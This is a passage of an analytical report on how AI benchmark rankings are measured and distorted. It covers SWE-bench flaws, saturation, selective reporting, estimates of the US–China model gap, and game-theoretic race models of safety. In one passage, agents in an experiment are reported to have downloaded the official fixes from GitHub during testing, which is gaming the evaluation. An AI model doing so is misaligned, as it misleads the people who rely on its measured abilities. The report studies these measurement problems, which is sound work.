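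A limit on answer length has a similar effect. Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, gave four small, older models the same school mathematics problems with different limits. Llama 3.3 led GPT-OSS by 62.4% to 48.6% at 256 tokens (word fragments), but GPT-OSS was clearly first at 1,024. The tightest limits cut off many answers.

Frontier models get far larger budgets, but these may still be too small. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that tests with fixed budgets can understate what agents can do, especially newer ones. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that more computing time raised success rates by up to 25%. A tight budget can therefore hide a new model's lead over an old one.

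More effort does not help on every task. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) reports that all eight models it tested on Terminal-Bench failed some tasks at their highest effort setting that they had solved at their lowest. Each model had only one run per setting, so chance could explain some of these failures.

Testing models at the same setting does not always change their ranking. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) compared how well models identify the meaning of a word in context. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 finished in the same order at a shared setting as at each model's best setting. But models with equal scores can differ widely in cost. When GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied on the Intelligence Index in September 2026, Artificial Analysis put the cost per task at $3.26 for Astra and $7.63 for Fable.

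### Why OpenAI stopped trusting SWE-bench Verified

Each task in SWE-bench Verified comes from a real problem report about public Python code. The model writes a fix, and hidden tests check it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark because of faulty tests and contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data.

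OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks, none of which its o3 model had solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. The tests for 49 tasks required details that the description left out, and the tests for another 26 checked for features that the description did not specify. One test required a function named "get_annotation", a name that does not appear in the description, so a working solution that used any other name would fail.

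OpenAI first found evidence of contamination in its own model, GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the task did not mention. The model's written reasoning included the parameter, along with information about it from the software's release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. Each of the three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks.

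This shows that all three models had seen some of the material, but not how many points each gained from it. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, while the leaders in February 2026 were 0.4 points, or two tasks, ahead of the next entry. A model that had memorized two or three more fixes than its rival could therefore have taken first place.

As METR (2026) notes, OpenAI had something to gain from discrediting the benchmark, because Anthropic's models had held the top score for most of the benchmark's history. But OpenAI's evidence also counted against its own model. In an online exchange with gwd, SWE-bench co-creator ofirpress defended the benchmark as still useful for models that score below the record of 93.9%. His defence addresses the complaint that the benchmark had become too easy, but not the complaints about faulty tests and memorised fixes.

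The tests can also be too lenient. METR asked maintainers of three of the benchmark's 12 repositories to review fixes by AI models, and found that many fixes that passed the tests were not good enough to merge.

Contamination can also happen during the test. In Liu and Han's early runs, the agents had web access, and the DeepSeek and Qwen agents downloaded the official fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the network. Scaffolds can leak answers too. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) cites a report that an official scaffold for τ-bench, a customer-service test, included examples that overlapped with the test set.

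### What replaced it

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The top score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. An automated review had identified 200 broken tasks, and human engineers had identified 249. Some tests rejected correct fixes and others accepted incomplete ones, so the errors could raise or lower a score.

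No single benchmark has become the standard. Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE, a set of 113 problems, according to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*. The current version of its coding index averages FrontierCode, Terminal-Bench and a set of questions about existing code, according to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*. Experienced open-source maintainers helped write FrontierCode, which took about 40 hours per task. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that FrontierCode wrongly accepts bad solutions 81% less often than SWE-bench Pro.

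Careful tests tend to be small, and the three in the coding index have 132, 66 and 124 tasks. If a model solves half the tasks in one run, the standard error is about 6.2 points on a 66-task test and 2.2 points on a 500-task test. Artificial Analysis runs every task three times, which removes only part of this error. The newer benchmarks have probably reduced systematic error but increased sampling error.

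### Scores near the ceiling

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that they have little room to improve. Their ranking then depends on the few tasks they still fail, many of which may be faulty.

Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified, so it passed about 475 of the 500 tasks. Even if it solved all 418 tasks in which OpenAI found no serious flaw, it must have passed at least about 57 of the 82 flawed ones. It could have memorized the fixes or guessed the hidden requirements, or the flaws may have been less serious than the reviewers thought.

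Suppose Model A solves 415 of the 418 sound tasks and 58 of the 82 flawed ones, while Model B solves 410 and 65. Model A does better on the sound tasks, but Model B scores higher overall, by 95.0% to 94.6%. Repeating the test would not correct this, because the same flawed tasks would favour B each time. Fixing flawed tasks and removing saturated ones can help, and Terminal-Bench 4.0 includes both changes.

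Kelly and colleagues got more information from a nearly saturated test by measuring consistency. They arranged their 544 questions in 136 groups of four similar versions and asked each question six times. From these answers they calculated how often a model would get every question in a group right four times in a row, which takes 16 correct answers. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged only 86% on this measure. The table shows those five and two Anthropic models:

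| Model | Single try (%) | Consistent (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 ± 1.5 | 92.4 ± 4.3 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 ± 1.5 | 86.9 ± 5.2 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 ± 1.5 | 85.8 ± 5.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 ± 1.6 | 83.4 ± 5.8 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 ± 1.7 | 80.5 ± 6.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 ± 2.2 | 73.7 ± 7.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 ± 2.6 | 63.0 ± 7.6 |

If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes were random, a 97.8% success rate would produce 16 correct answers in a row only about 70% of the time. Its actual result was much better because it failed the same few questions repeatedly.

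Requiring consistency increased Astra's lead over Opus 5.5 from 6.6 to 29.4 points. The intervals also widened, so the lead did not become four or five times as certain. The order changed little, with only two pairs of neighbours swapping places among the top eight models. Consistency matters most to someone who wants a model to work unattended, and for that purpose the single-try scores understate the gaps between the leading models.

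Even an easy test can contain faulty questions. Kelly and colleagues had 251 groups of questions that people could reliably solve, and discarded 115 after finding ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers and other faults. Scoring rules also affect results. Opus 5.5 refused to answer on 1.6% of attempts, which lowered its consistency score by 4.4 points. Counting refusals, cut-off answers and technical errors as correct would make three pairs of adjacent models swap places in the ranking, though none in the top seven.

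### What developers choose to publish

A developer can choose which benchmark, scaffold, effort setting and run to report, so a ranking can be wrong even if every published score is accurate. Zhang and colleagues report that xAI's Grok 4 scored 58.6% on SWE-bench Verified in the SWE-agent scaffold and 72% to 75% in xAI's own. Comparing the higher figure with a rival's SWE-agent score would give Grok 4 an advantage of about 15 points that did not come from the model.

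Choosing the best run has a smaller effect. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) found that scores from repeated runs on SWE-bench Verified had a standard deviation of more than 1.5 points. If the standard deviation were 1.5 points, publishing the best of five runs would raise a developer's score by about 1.7 points on average. Meta made the same kind of selection on Arena, but it chose among different private versions of Llama 4 instead of repeated runs of one model.

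Developers also leave out tasks that do not work on their machines. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks and Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 489. A model that solved 75% of 477 tasks would drop to 71.5% if it failed all 23 missing ones. The real effect is probably much smaller. When Epoch AI checked the effect of its own 16 exclusions, GPT-5 Mini's score changed by only 0.1 points.

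Independent charts can repeat developers' choices. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* shows each model at its best-performing effort setting, and the models ran in different scaffolds. This fairly shows what each product can do at its best, but it does not compare the models under equal conditions.

### Releases and laboratories

A public ranking compares only released models, so it cannot show which laboratory has the best model. Claude Fable 5.2's five-point lead on the ECI in November 2026 lasted only about a week, until OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Training and testing a frontier model takes much longer than a week, so OpenAI almost certainly had that model, or one very like it, while Fable 5.2 was in the lead. Anthropic may also have had something better than Fable 5.2. The gap between the laboratories' best models could therefore have been larger or smaller than five points, or OpenAI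 could have been ahead.

Different release schedules alone can make one laboratory appear to lead. If two laboratories are equally capable but one takes six weeks longer to release each model, the slower one will look about 1.6 points behind at the recent pace of 14 ECI points a year. A developer that spends those six weeks on safety testing will therefore look less capable than it is.

Outsiders can measure the gap between a public and a withheld version of a model only when both have published scores, and most internal models have none. The gap was half a point on SWE-bench Verified between Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and 30 places on Arena between the two versions of Llama 4 Maverick.

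Rivals therefore have to guess. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a theoretical study of two competing AI firms, points out that a longer delay before deployment lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival can respond.

### When many imperfect tests agree

Tests have different faults, so when gaps are large, a model that does well on nearly all of them is probably good. In Liu and Han's experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 solved at least 36 of the 45 hard tasks in each of three scaffolds, while none of the other six models run in all three ever solved more than 27. Opus 5.5 would have ranked first among these seven whichever of the three scaffolds each model used. But most of the other six were smaller or cheaper models. Opus 5.5's predecessor, Claude Opus 5, solved 35 or 36 of the tasks in Claude Code, and the experiment could not distinguish the two Opus models.

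Zhang and colleagues object that errors from scaffolds do not average out to zero. A company may use a well-tuned scaffold on every test, and several programming benchmarks draw on the same public code. Suppose that, in a comparison of two models, each benchmark has an independent error of about 4 points and all of them share an error of about 2. Averaging nine benchmarks leaves a typical error of 2.4 points, and averaging a hundred still leaves 2.0. An error of that size is small enough to detect a ten-point lead but not a one-point lead.

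A model's rank can also depend on the test. Claude Fable 5.2 was first on the Intelligence Index and roughly tied for first on the ECI in November, but ninth on *Humanity's First Exam*, where all eight models above it came from OpenAI and Google. Most of the wrong answers on that exam involved reading images. Fable was among the leaders in difficult professional and scientific work, but not in reliably answering easy visual questions.

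## How the gap between American and Chinese models is measured

The choice of test matters just as much in comparisons between countries. In April 2026, Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) said that the performance gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed". On 1 May, CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the American frontier. The two findings are compatible because Stanford compared users' votes on Arena, while CAISI compared success rates on difficult tasks. The findings also depend on how Stanford converted its scores into a percentage and how CAISI converted its scores into months.

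### The 2.7% gap on Arena

Stanford HAI's figure of 2.7% comes from two Arena ratings in March 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, the highest-rated American model, had 1,503 points, and Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, the highest-rated Chinese model, had 1,464. The 39-point gap is 2.7% of the Chinese model's rating.

That percentage means very little, because the zero point of Arena's scale is arbitrary. If Arena subtracted 1,000 points from every rating, the two models would have 503 and 464 points and the same gap would be 8.4%; if it added 1,000, the gap would be 1.6%. The percentage also depends on which model is the base. Stanford HAI puts the lead of the best closed model over the best open-weight one at 3.3% in one place and 3.4% in another, probably because it divided the 49-point gap by the higher rating the first time and the lower rating the second.

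The predicted win rate does not have this problem. With a 39-point lead, Opus 4.6 would win about 56% of its battles against Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview.

Stanford HAI gives the two ratings without confidence intervals, but Arena's intervals for other leading models allow an estimate. In January 2026, the best models from Google and xAI each had an interval of ±5 points. If the two models in March had the same, the 95% interval for the gap between them would run from 32 to 46 points. Even with ±10 for each model, it would run from 25 to 53 points, which corresponds to a win rate of 54% to 58% for the American model. The American lead was therefore statistically significant but small in practice, at least for someone choosing a chatbot.

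The ratings also do not show that the gap was still closing. In February 2025, DeepSeek-R1 was only 5 points behind the leading American model, close enough to be a tie. Thirteen months later, the gap was almost eight times as large. Stanford HAI describes this as fluctuation within a narrow range, which is reasonable compared with the much larger American lead in 2023.

The bigger problem is using Arena to measure general capability. OpenAI's best model was 22 points behind Anthropic's on the March board, more than half of the supposed gap between the two countries. Yet that month, according to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro set a record on the ECI. A 39-point gap in Arena's vote-based scores could go with a large difference in capability or with hardly any.

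### How CAISI arrived at eight months

CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It chose the benchmarks before seeing the results, and gave all models the same kind of scaffold and the same compute limits. Two of the benchmarks were held out, meaning their tasks were not public. One was PortBench, a CAISI-built benchmark in which a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language. The other was a restricted set of puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning.

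CAISI then put the models on one scale with a simpler version of the ECI's formula, in which a model with capability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *δ* with probability σ(*θ* − *δ*). Unlike the ECI, CAISI's version fits individual tasks instead of whole benchmarks and gives them all the same slope. CAISI weights the five fields equally. On the resulting scale, a model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task.

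DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 ± 28 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 ± 28 (95% intervals). If the errors are independent, the gap is 460 ± 40 points. Chance in the choice of tasks cannot explain a gap that large. A 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high, so it would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving.

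CAISI converted the gap from points to months by plotting each country's record-holding models against their release dates, fitting a straight line to each set and comparing the two lines. It also noted that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. CAISI published no uncertainty interval for the eight-month figure.

DeepSeek's own results gave a very different answer. On the benchmarks in its technical report, V4 Pro was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. CAISI's scores show where the disagreement comes from:

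| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (programming, held out) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, held out) | 79% | 63% | 46% |

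DeepSeek's model was roughly level with Opus 4.6 on the first four tests and 14 to 17 points behind on the last three. In December 2025, CAISI had reported a similar pattern for an earlier Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking. It nearly matched GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro (89.3% vs. 89.8%) but was far behind on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks (40.0% vs. 73.5%).

One explanation is that Chinese developers train their models more heavily for the public tests. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* supports this. It compared open-weight models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, with closed ones on 17 benchmarks. The open models were 8 to 10 months behind on the private benchmarks but only 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones. However, private tests may differ from public ones in other ways. DeepSeek's model also did badly on the cybersecurity test in CAISI's table, which is public, so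 some of the gap probably reflects weaker hacking and agent skills rather than inflated scores elsewhere.

CAISI's equal weighting of fields is also open to question. Only one of the nine tests, ARC-AGI-2, covered abstract reasoning, yet that field counted for as much as mathematics, which had three tests. Someone who cared mostly about science and mathematics could use the same results to argue that the lag was much shorter than eight months.

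### CAISI's stake in the result

CAISI is part of the Department of Commerce, and the US government has an interest in showing that American models lead. CAISI announced its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek under a headline that included the words "Finds Shortcomings and Risks", and discussed possible dangers to US national security in the same announcement. Outsiders cannot check PortBench, because its tasks are secret.

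But several details count in CAISI's favour. It reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond to check it was running the model properly. It reported that V4 Pro cost less than the comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. When it later tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, it used Z.ai's recommended instructions for mathematics, which raised the scores by 5% to 10%.

The best check on CAISI's result comes from Epoch AI, which is not part of any government and also rated V4 Pro close to GPT-5. In Epoch's September 2026 data, V4 Pro scored 149.2 on the ECI and GPT-5 scored 150.0. The two measurements share some benchmarks, so they are not fully independent, but the match with GPT-5 does not rest only on CAISI's secret tests.

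### Turning points into months

A lead in months is how long ago the leader had a model as good as the follower's best model now. The definition sounds exact, but models come out weeks or months apart and rarely have the same score, so an analyst needs a rule for matching them. DeepSeek released V4 Pro on 24 April 2026. Applying six reasonable rules to Epoch AI's September scores gives these lags:

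| Rule | American reference point | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Last day the American leader was no more than one point better | GPT-5, until 7 October 2025 | 6.5 |
| Points behind the leader, if DeepSeek had released two days earlier | GPT-5.4 Pro, 9.3 points ahead | 8.0 |
| Release of the first American model with a higher score | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 8.5 |
| Day the American trend line passed 149.2 | mid-July 2025 | 9.2 |
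| Release of the last American record-holder with a lower score | o3-pro, 10 June 2025 | 10.4 |
| Points behind the leader on release | GPT-5.5 Pro, 12.5 points ahead | 10.7 |

The rules based on points convert the gap into time by dividing it by 14 points a year, the recent pace of the American frontier. They are sensitive to timing, because OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro the day before V4 Pro came out, and that alone adds 2.7 months to the lag. Under the rules based on dates, a small change in score can also shift the lag sharply. If V4 Pro had scored 0.06 points higher, GPT-5 Pro would also have been within the one-point margin, and the lag in the first row would have been 5.2 months instead of 6.5.

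Uncertainty in the score matters even more. V4 Pro's 90% interval runs from 147.5 to 151.2. At the bottom of that range, the first American model to score higher is o3-pro, and the lag is 10.4 months. At the top, it is Gemini 3 Pro, and the lag is 5.2 months. The lag of "about 8 months" on this index is therefore better reported as five to ten months, and even that range doesn't include any error in the American scores.

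The measured gap also depends on which Chinese model is used. The best Chinese model on the ECI that week was Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which came out four days before V4 Pro and scored 151.0. The first American model to beat that score was then only five months old.

Epoch AI uses the rule in the first row of the table to calculate the lag for every day since 2023, then averages the results to avoid relying on a single model. By this measure, Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. The lag grows by a day each day until a better Chinese model comes out, and then it drops. It reached 14 months in May 2024 because until then no Chinese model had matched GPT-4, released in March 2023. The data end in December 2025, so the average excludes Chinese models released in 2026.

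Epoch AI used a different rule to measure how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones from January to May 2026. It counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed model if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of resamples of the data, meaning the closed model was not significantly better. Under this rule, the average lag was four months. It rose to six months when the open model had to have the higher score outright. The average gap in scores was 8 points, with a 90% interval from 7 to 11. At 14 points a year, that is about seven months, with a range from six to more than nine.

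The four-month lag in Epoch AI's headline would be shorter if the scores were noisier, because noise makes it easier for an open model to tie statistically with a recent closed one. A reader could therefore mistake poor measurement for fast progress. Epoch AI warns that its estimate may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed developers do not always release their best models.

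### The models of summer 2026

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was then six months old, and similar in cybersecurity to Claude Opus 4.6, which was just over four months old. Z.ai had claimed that the model's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would have put it less than about two months behind. CAISI disagreed, mainly because GLM-5.2 solved 41.7% of PortBench, compared with 60.7% for Opus 4.8.

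The estimated gap fell from eight months for V4 Pro to six in the later report, but CAISI had also changed its tests. The new set included ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in attacking a web browser's code, and left out ARC-AGI-2, the test on which V4 Pro had trailed Opus 4.6 by the most. The drop could reflect a better Chinese model, a set of tests that was easier for Chinese models, or both. CAISI added 95% confidence bands around the two trend lines in the later report but did not convert them into a range of months.

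A month later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which was much stronger. In Moonshot's published results on 35 benchmarks, Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) objected that 24 of the 35 benchmarks tested vision or agent skills and that none covered cybersecurity, biology or very long documents.

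scaling01 estimated the lag in several ways. On Artificial Analysis's index, Kimi K3 was about 1.5 months behind. On the ECI it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind, judging by the American models just above and below it, or 6.1 months by trend lines. scaling01 preferred the ECI because Artificial Analysis chose its weights by hand and put 58% of them on agent tasks and short coding problems. That is a fair objection to treating the index as a measure of general ability, though a company that wants a model for exactly those tasks might prefer the 1.5-month figure.

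scaling01 had to estimate Kimi K3's ECI score from early results. Epoch AI's September figure was higher, 157.3, with a 90% interval from 154.7 to 159.7. Claude Fable 5, the leader when Kimi K3 came out, had 162.5. The gap of 5.2 points converts to 4.4 months. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the 90% interval for the gap runs from 1.1 to 9.2 points, or from about one month to about eight. Errors that the models share would narrow this range. Even so, zero is just outside a 95% interval, so the data are good enough to show that the American model was ahead but not to say whether the lead was large or small.

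The day before Kimi K3's release, the best Chinese model on the ECI was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, and the first American record-holder to score higher had come out 7.1 months earlier. Kimi K3 shortened this lag by 2.7 months overnight. Anyone who wants to report that the gap has shrunk or grown can usually find two dates that support the claim.

Kimi K3 did far worse on cybersecurity tests than on general ones. In a joint test by CAISI and the UK's AISI, it scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, according to ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*. The top American models averaged 76.2%. They also ran code of their choice on 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 never did. For a government worried about cyberattacks, this gap matters more than the one on any general index.

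### Looking forward instead of back

All these lags are backward-looking. A rival government may care more about the forward gap, or how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. The two gaps are equal only if both sides improve at the same pace. scaling01 extended the Chinese trend on the ECI and predicted that a Chinese model would match Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after that model's launch, with a 90% range of roughly 9 to 14 months. This forward gap is nearly twice the backward one, but it is a forecast, and the next strong Chinese release could overturn it.

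Release schedules distort comparisons between countries as well as between companies. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch on 7 April. If Chinese laboratories wait less time before releasing a model, as scaling01 believes, their true lag is longer than the gap between public release dates.

The practical meaning of a lag in months depends on how fast models improve. scaling01 estimates that models' time horizons in software engineering, the length of tasks they can handle, double about every four months. At that pace, a model with an eight-month lead can handle tasks four times as long, and one with a three-month lead about 1.7 times as long.

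### Open-weight models in December 2026

The latest figures are for open-weight models. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measured how long open models took to reach scores that closed ones had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Kimi's gap sounds larger in points than in days. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) noted that it was still 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models on the Intelligence Index.

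The lag of open-weight models has often been a good proxy for the lag of Chinese models, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are closed. But the two lags can differ. Ergo, an open-weight American model, was almost three months further behind than the Chinese model.

Other estimates of the open-weight lag range widely. Mozilla, which promotes open software, put it at about 4.4 months in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), using METR's time-horizon data. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* says that open models have always been 6 to 18 months behind. Part of the disagreement comes from old tests, since a follower will eventually catch up on any fixed set of tests, even if the leader has moved on to harder problems. DeepSeek V3 had practically matched GPT-4o by December 2024 on a measure from SemiAnalysis, a research firm, with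 94.1 points to 95.5. But OpenAI had released o1 nine days before DeepSeek V3 came out, and o1 scored almost ten points higher than DeepSeek V3 on the ECI.

### Is the gap closing?

The evidence that American models are ahead is much stronger than the evidence on the size of their lead. Every model that led the ECI from 2023 to 2025 was American, as was every leading model in Epoch AI's 2026 data. American models also led in CAISI's tests and on the Intelligence Index. No Chinese model clearly led any broad measure of capability in 2026, though Chinese models have led particular tests, such as Arena's web-development board, where Kimi K3 took first place in July.

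Estimates of the gap differ even within a single season. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3%, "the lowest on record". In November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a lag of up to nine months. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had put the lag at 3 to 12 months in a report translated into Chinese in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026). The Chinese editors advised readers to treat the report critically, as an American projection rather than objective fact. Chinese measurements need the same caution. SuperCLUE, which declared Chinese open-source models to be leading globally in its 2024 report, tests models in Chinese, so its results may not carry over to work in English.

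Percentages are a poor way to track the gap over time. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, put the Chinese shortfall at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Percentages make more sense for benchmark scores than for Arena ratings, which have no real zero, but they still depend on how hard the test is. A model that solves 94 tasks when its rival solves 100 is 6% behind, and the same two models could be 30% apart on a harder test. As models master a benchmark, the percentage gap shrinks whether or not the follower is catching up.

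Trend lines also differ on whether the gap is closing. Mozilla found that open models' time horizons were doubling every 3.9 months and closed models' every 5.5 months. At those rates, the lag would disappear in less than a year. The analyst scaling01 projected from Artificial Analysis's index that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027, but found no point at which they would catch up on the ECI.

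Dborin made one such forecast in *Prediction*, extending the trend in the lag between open and closed models on the Intelligence Index to predict that a frontier open-source model would come out on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka found the leading Chinese open model to be 93 days behind.

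## How beliefs about a lead change safety in models of a race

CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own results put it about two months behind. Each side's care over safety could depend on which figure it believes and which it thinks its rival believes. In a mathematical model of a race, a theorist can isolate this effect by changing the competitors' beliefs and holding everything else fixed. Such models show which assumptions make a belief dangerous, though not how real companies behave.

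### The leader's safety when everyone knows the lead

Much of this work starts from a model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions:

- Each team has a capability, *c*, somewhere between 0 and a maximum, *µ*.
- It chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
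- Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works.

The last quantity, *e*, is the enmity between the teams. At 0 a team does not care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

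Capability and safety share a unit in the model, so a follower can cancel a lead of 0.2 by giving up 0.2 more safety than the leader does. Suppose that dropping all safety work would save a developer three months. At the recent pace of 14 ECI points a year, three months are worth 3.5 points. A one-point ECI lead would then be about 0.29 in the model. A five-point lead would be above 1, so a follower could not overcome it even by dropping all safety work.

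Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by *Δ*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only with safety below *s* − *Δ*. Winning therefore gives the follower a payoff of just under *s* − *Δ*, while losing gives it (1 − *e*)*s*. Cutting corners to win is worthwhile if

*s* − *Δ* > (1 − *e*)*s*, or *s* > *Δ*/*e*.

The leader can therefore choose a safety level of up to *Δ*/*e*, because any higher level would make it worthwhile for the follower to overtake. If the lead is at least *e*, the leader can be completely safe.

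With *e* = 0.5, a lead of 0.4 allows safety of 0.8, so the chance of disaster is 20%. Halving the lead to 0.2 halves safety to 0.4 and triples the chance of disaster to 60%. If the teams are exactly level, safety falls to zero.

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) study a more general version of the model and also give the follower's choice of safety, (1 − *e*)*Δ*/*e*, which is exactly *Δ* below the leader's. The follower still loses, but it stays close enough that the leader would lose by choosing any more safety.

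### What happens when someone is wrong about the lead

Armstrong and colleagues compare teams that know the capabilities with teams that do not, but they leave out teams that are confidently wrong about them. Such mistakes are likely with AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that nobody can count AI capability the way they count planes or missiles, so rivals may judge the balance of power differently. They worry that two states could go to war because both expect to win, and the same disagreement also matters for safety.

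The results in the table follow from the two formulas above, with *e* set to 0.5. Each team chooses its safety as if its rival shared its belief about the lead. The last column gives the result if the team with the correct belief knows about the other's mistake.

| True lead | Leader believes | Follower believes | Winner and its safety | If the correct team knows of the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
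| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Leader, 0.8 | |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Leader, 0.4 | |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Leader, 0.4 | Leader, 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | Follower, 0.2 | Leader, 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Leader, 0.4 | |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Follower, 0.4 | |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | Follower, 0.2 | Follower, just under 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Leader, 0.4 | Leader, 0.6 |

If the true lead is 0.4 but both teams believe it is 0.2, safety falls from 0.8 to 0.4. The leader halves its safety to hold off a challenge the follower would not have gained from making. A widely believed report that a gap has "effectively closed" could have this effect if the gap was still large.

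An exaggerated lead can make the outcome safer or more dangerous. Suppose the true lead is 0.2, but the leader alone believes it is 0.4. The leader then chooses a safety level of 0.8 instead of the 0.4 it would choose with accurate beliefs. A follower that knows about this mistake can win with safety just under 0.6, which gives it a payoff of almost 0.6 instead of the 0.4 it would get by losing. The chance of disaster is then about 40%, compared with 60% if nobody had believed the exaggerated lead. A follower that does not know about the mistake expects the leader to choose 0.4, so it chooses 0.2 and unexpectedly wins, which raises the chance of disaster to 80%.

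The largest loss of safety comes when the leader correctly believes it has a large lead but the follower thinks the lead is small. The leader takes care because it feels secure, while the follower neglects safety because it thinks the race is close. The follower then wins with a safety of 0.2, when the leader would have won with 0.8. If CAISI was right, American developers who believed its estimate of an eight-month lead and Chinese developers who believed DeepSeek's estimate of two months would be in roughly this position.

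The surprise wins are less certain than the other results in the table. A follower that expects to lose gets the same payoff at every safety level at which it would lose, so it has no strong reason to cut corners as far as the formula implies. If it chose complete safety instead, the overconfident leader would win with safety of 0.8. This problem doesn't affect the fall from 0.8 to 0.4 when both teams underestimate the lead, because that fall comes from the leader's own choice.

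### Why more information can raise the risk

Armstrong and colleagues are best known for finding that teams can be safer when they know less. They compare three situations. In the first, no team knows any capability, even its own. In the second, each team knows only its own. In the third, every team knows every capability, as it would with a perfect public ranking. With two teams, the winner's safety is:

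- no information: *µ*/(2*e*)
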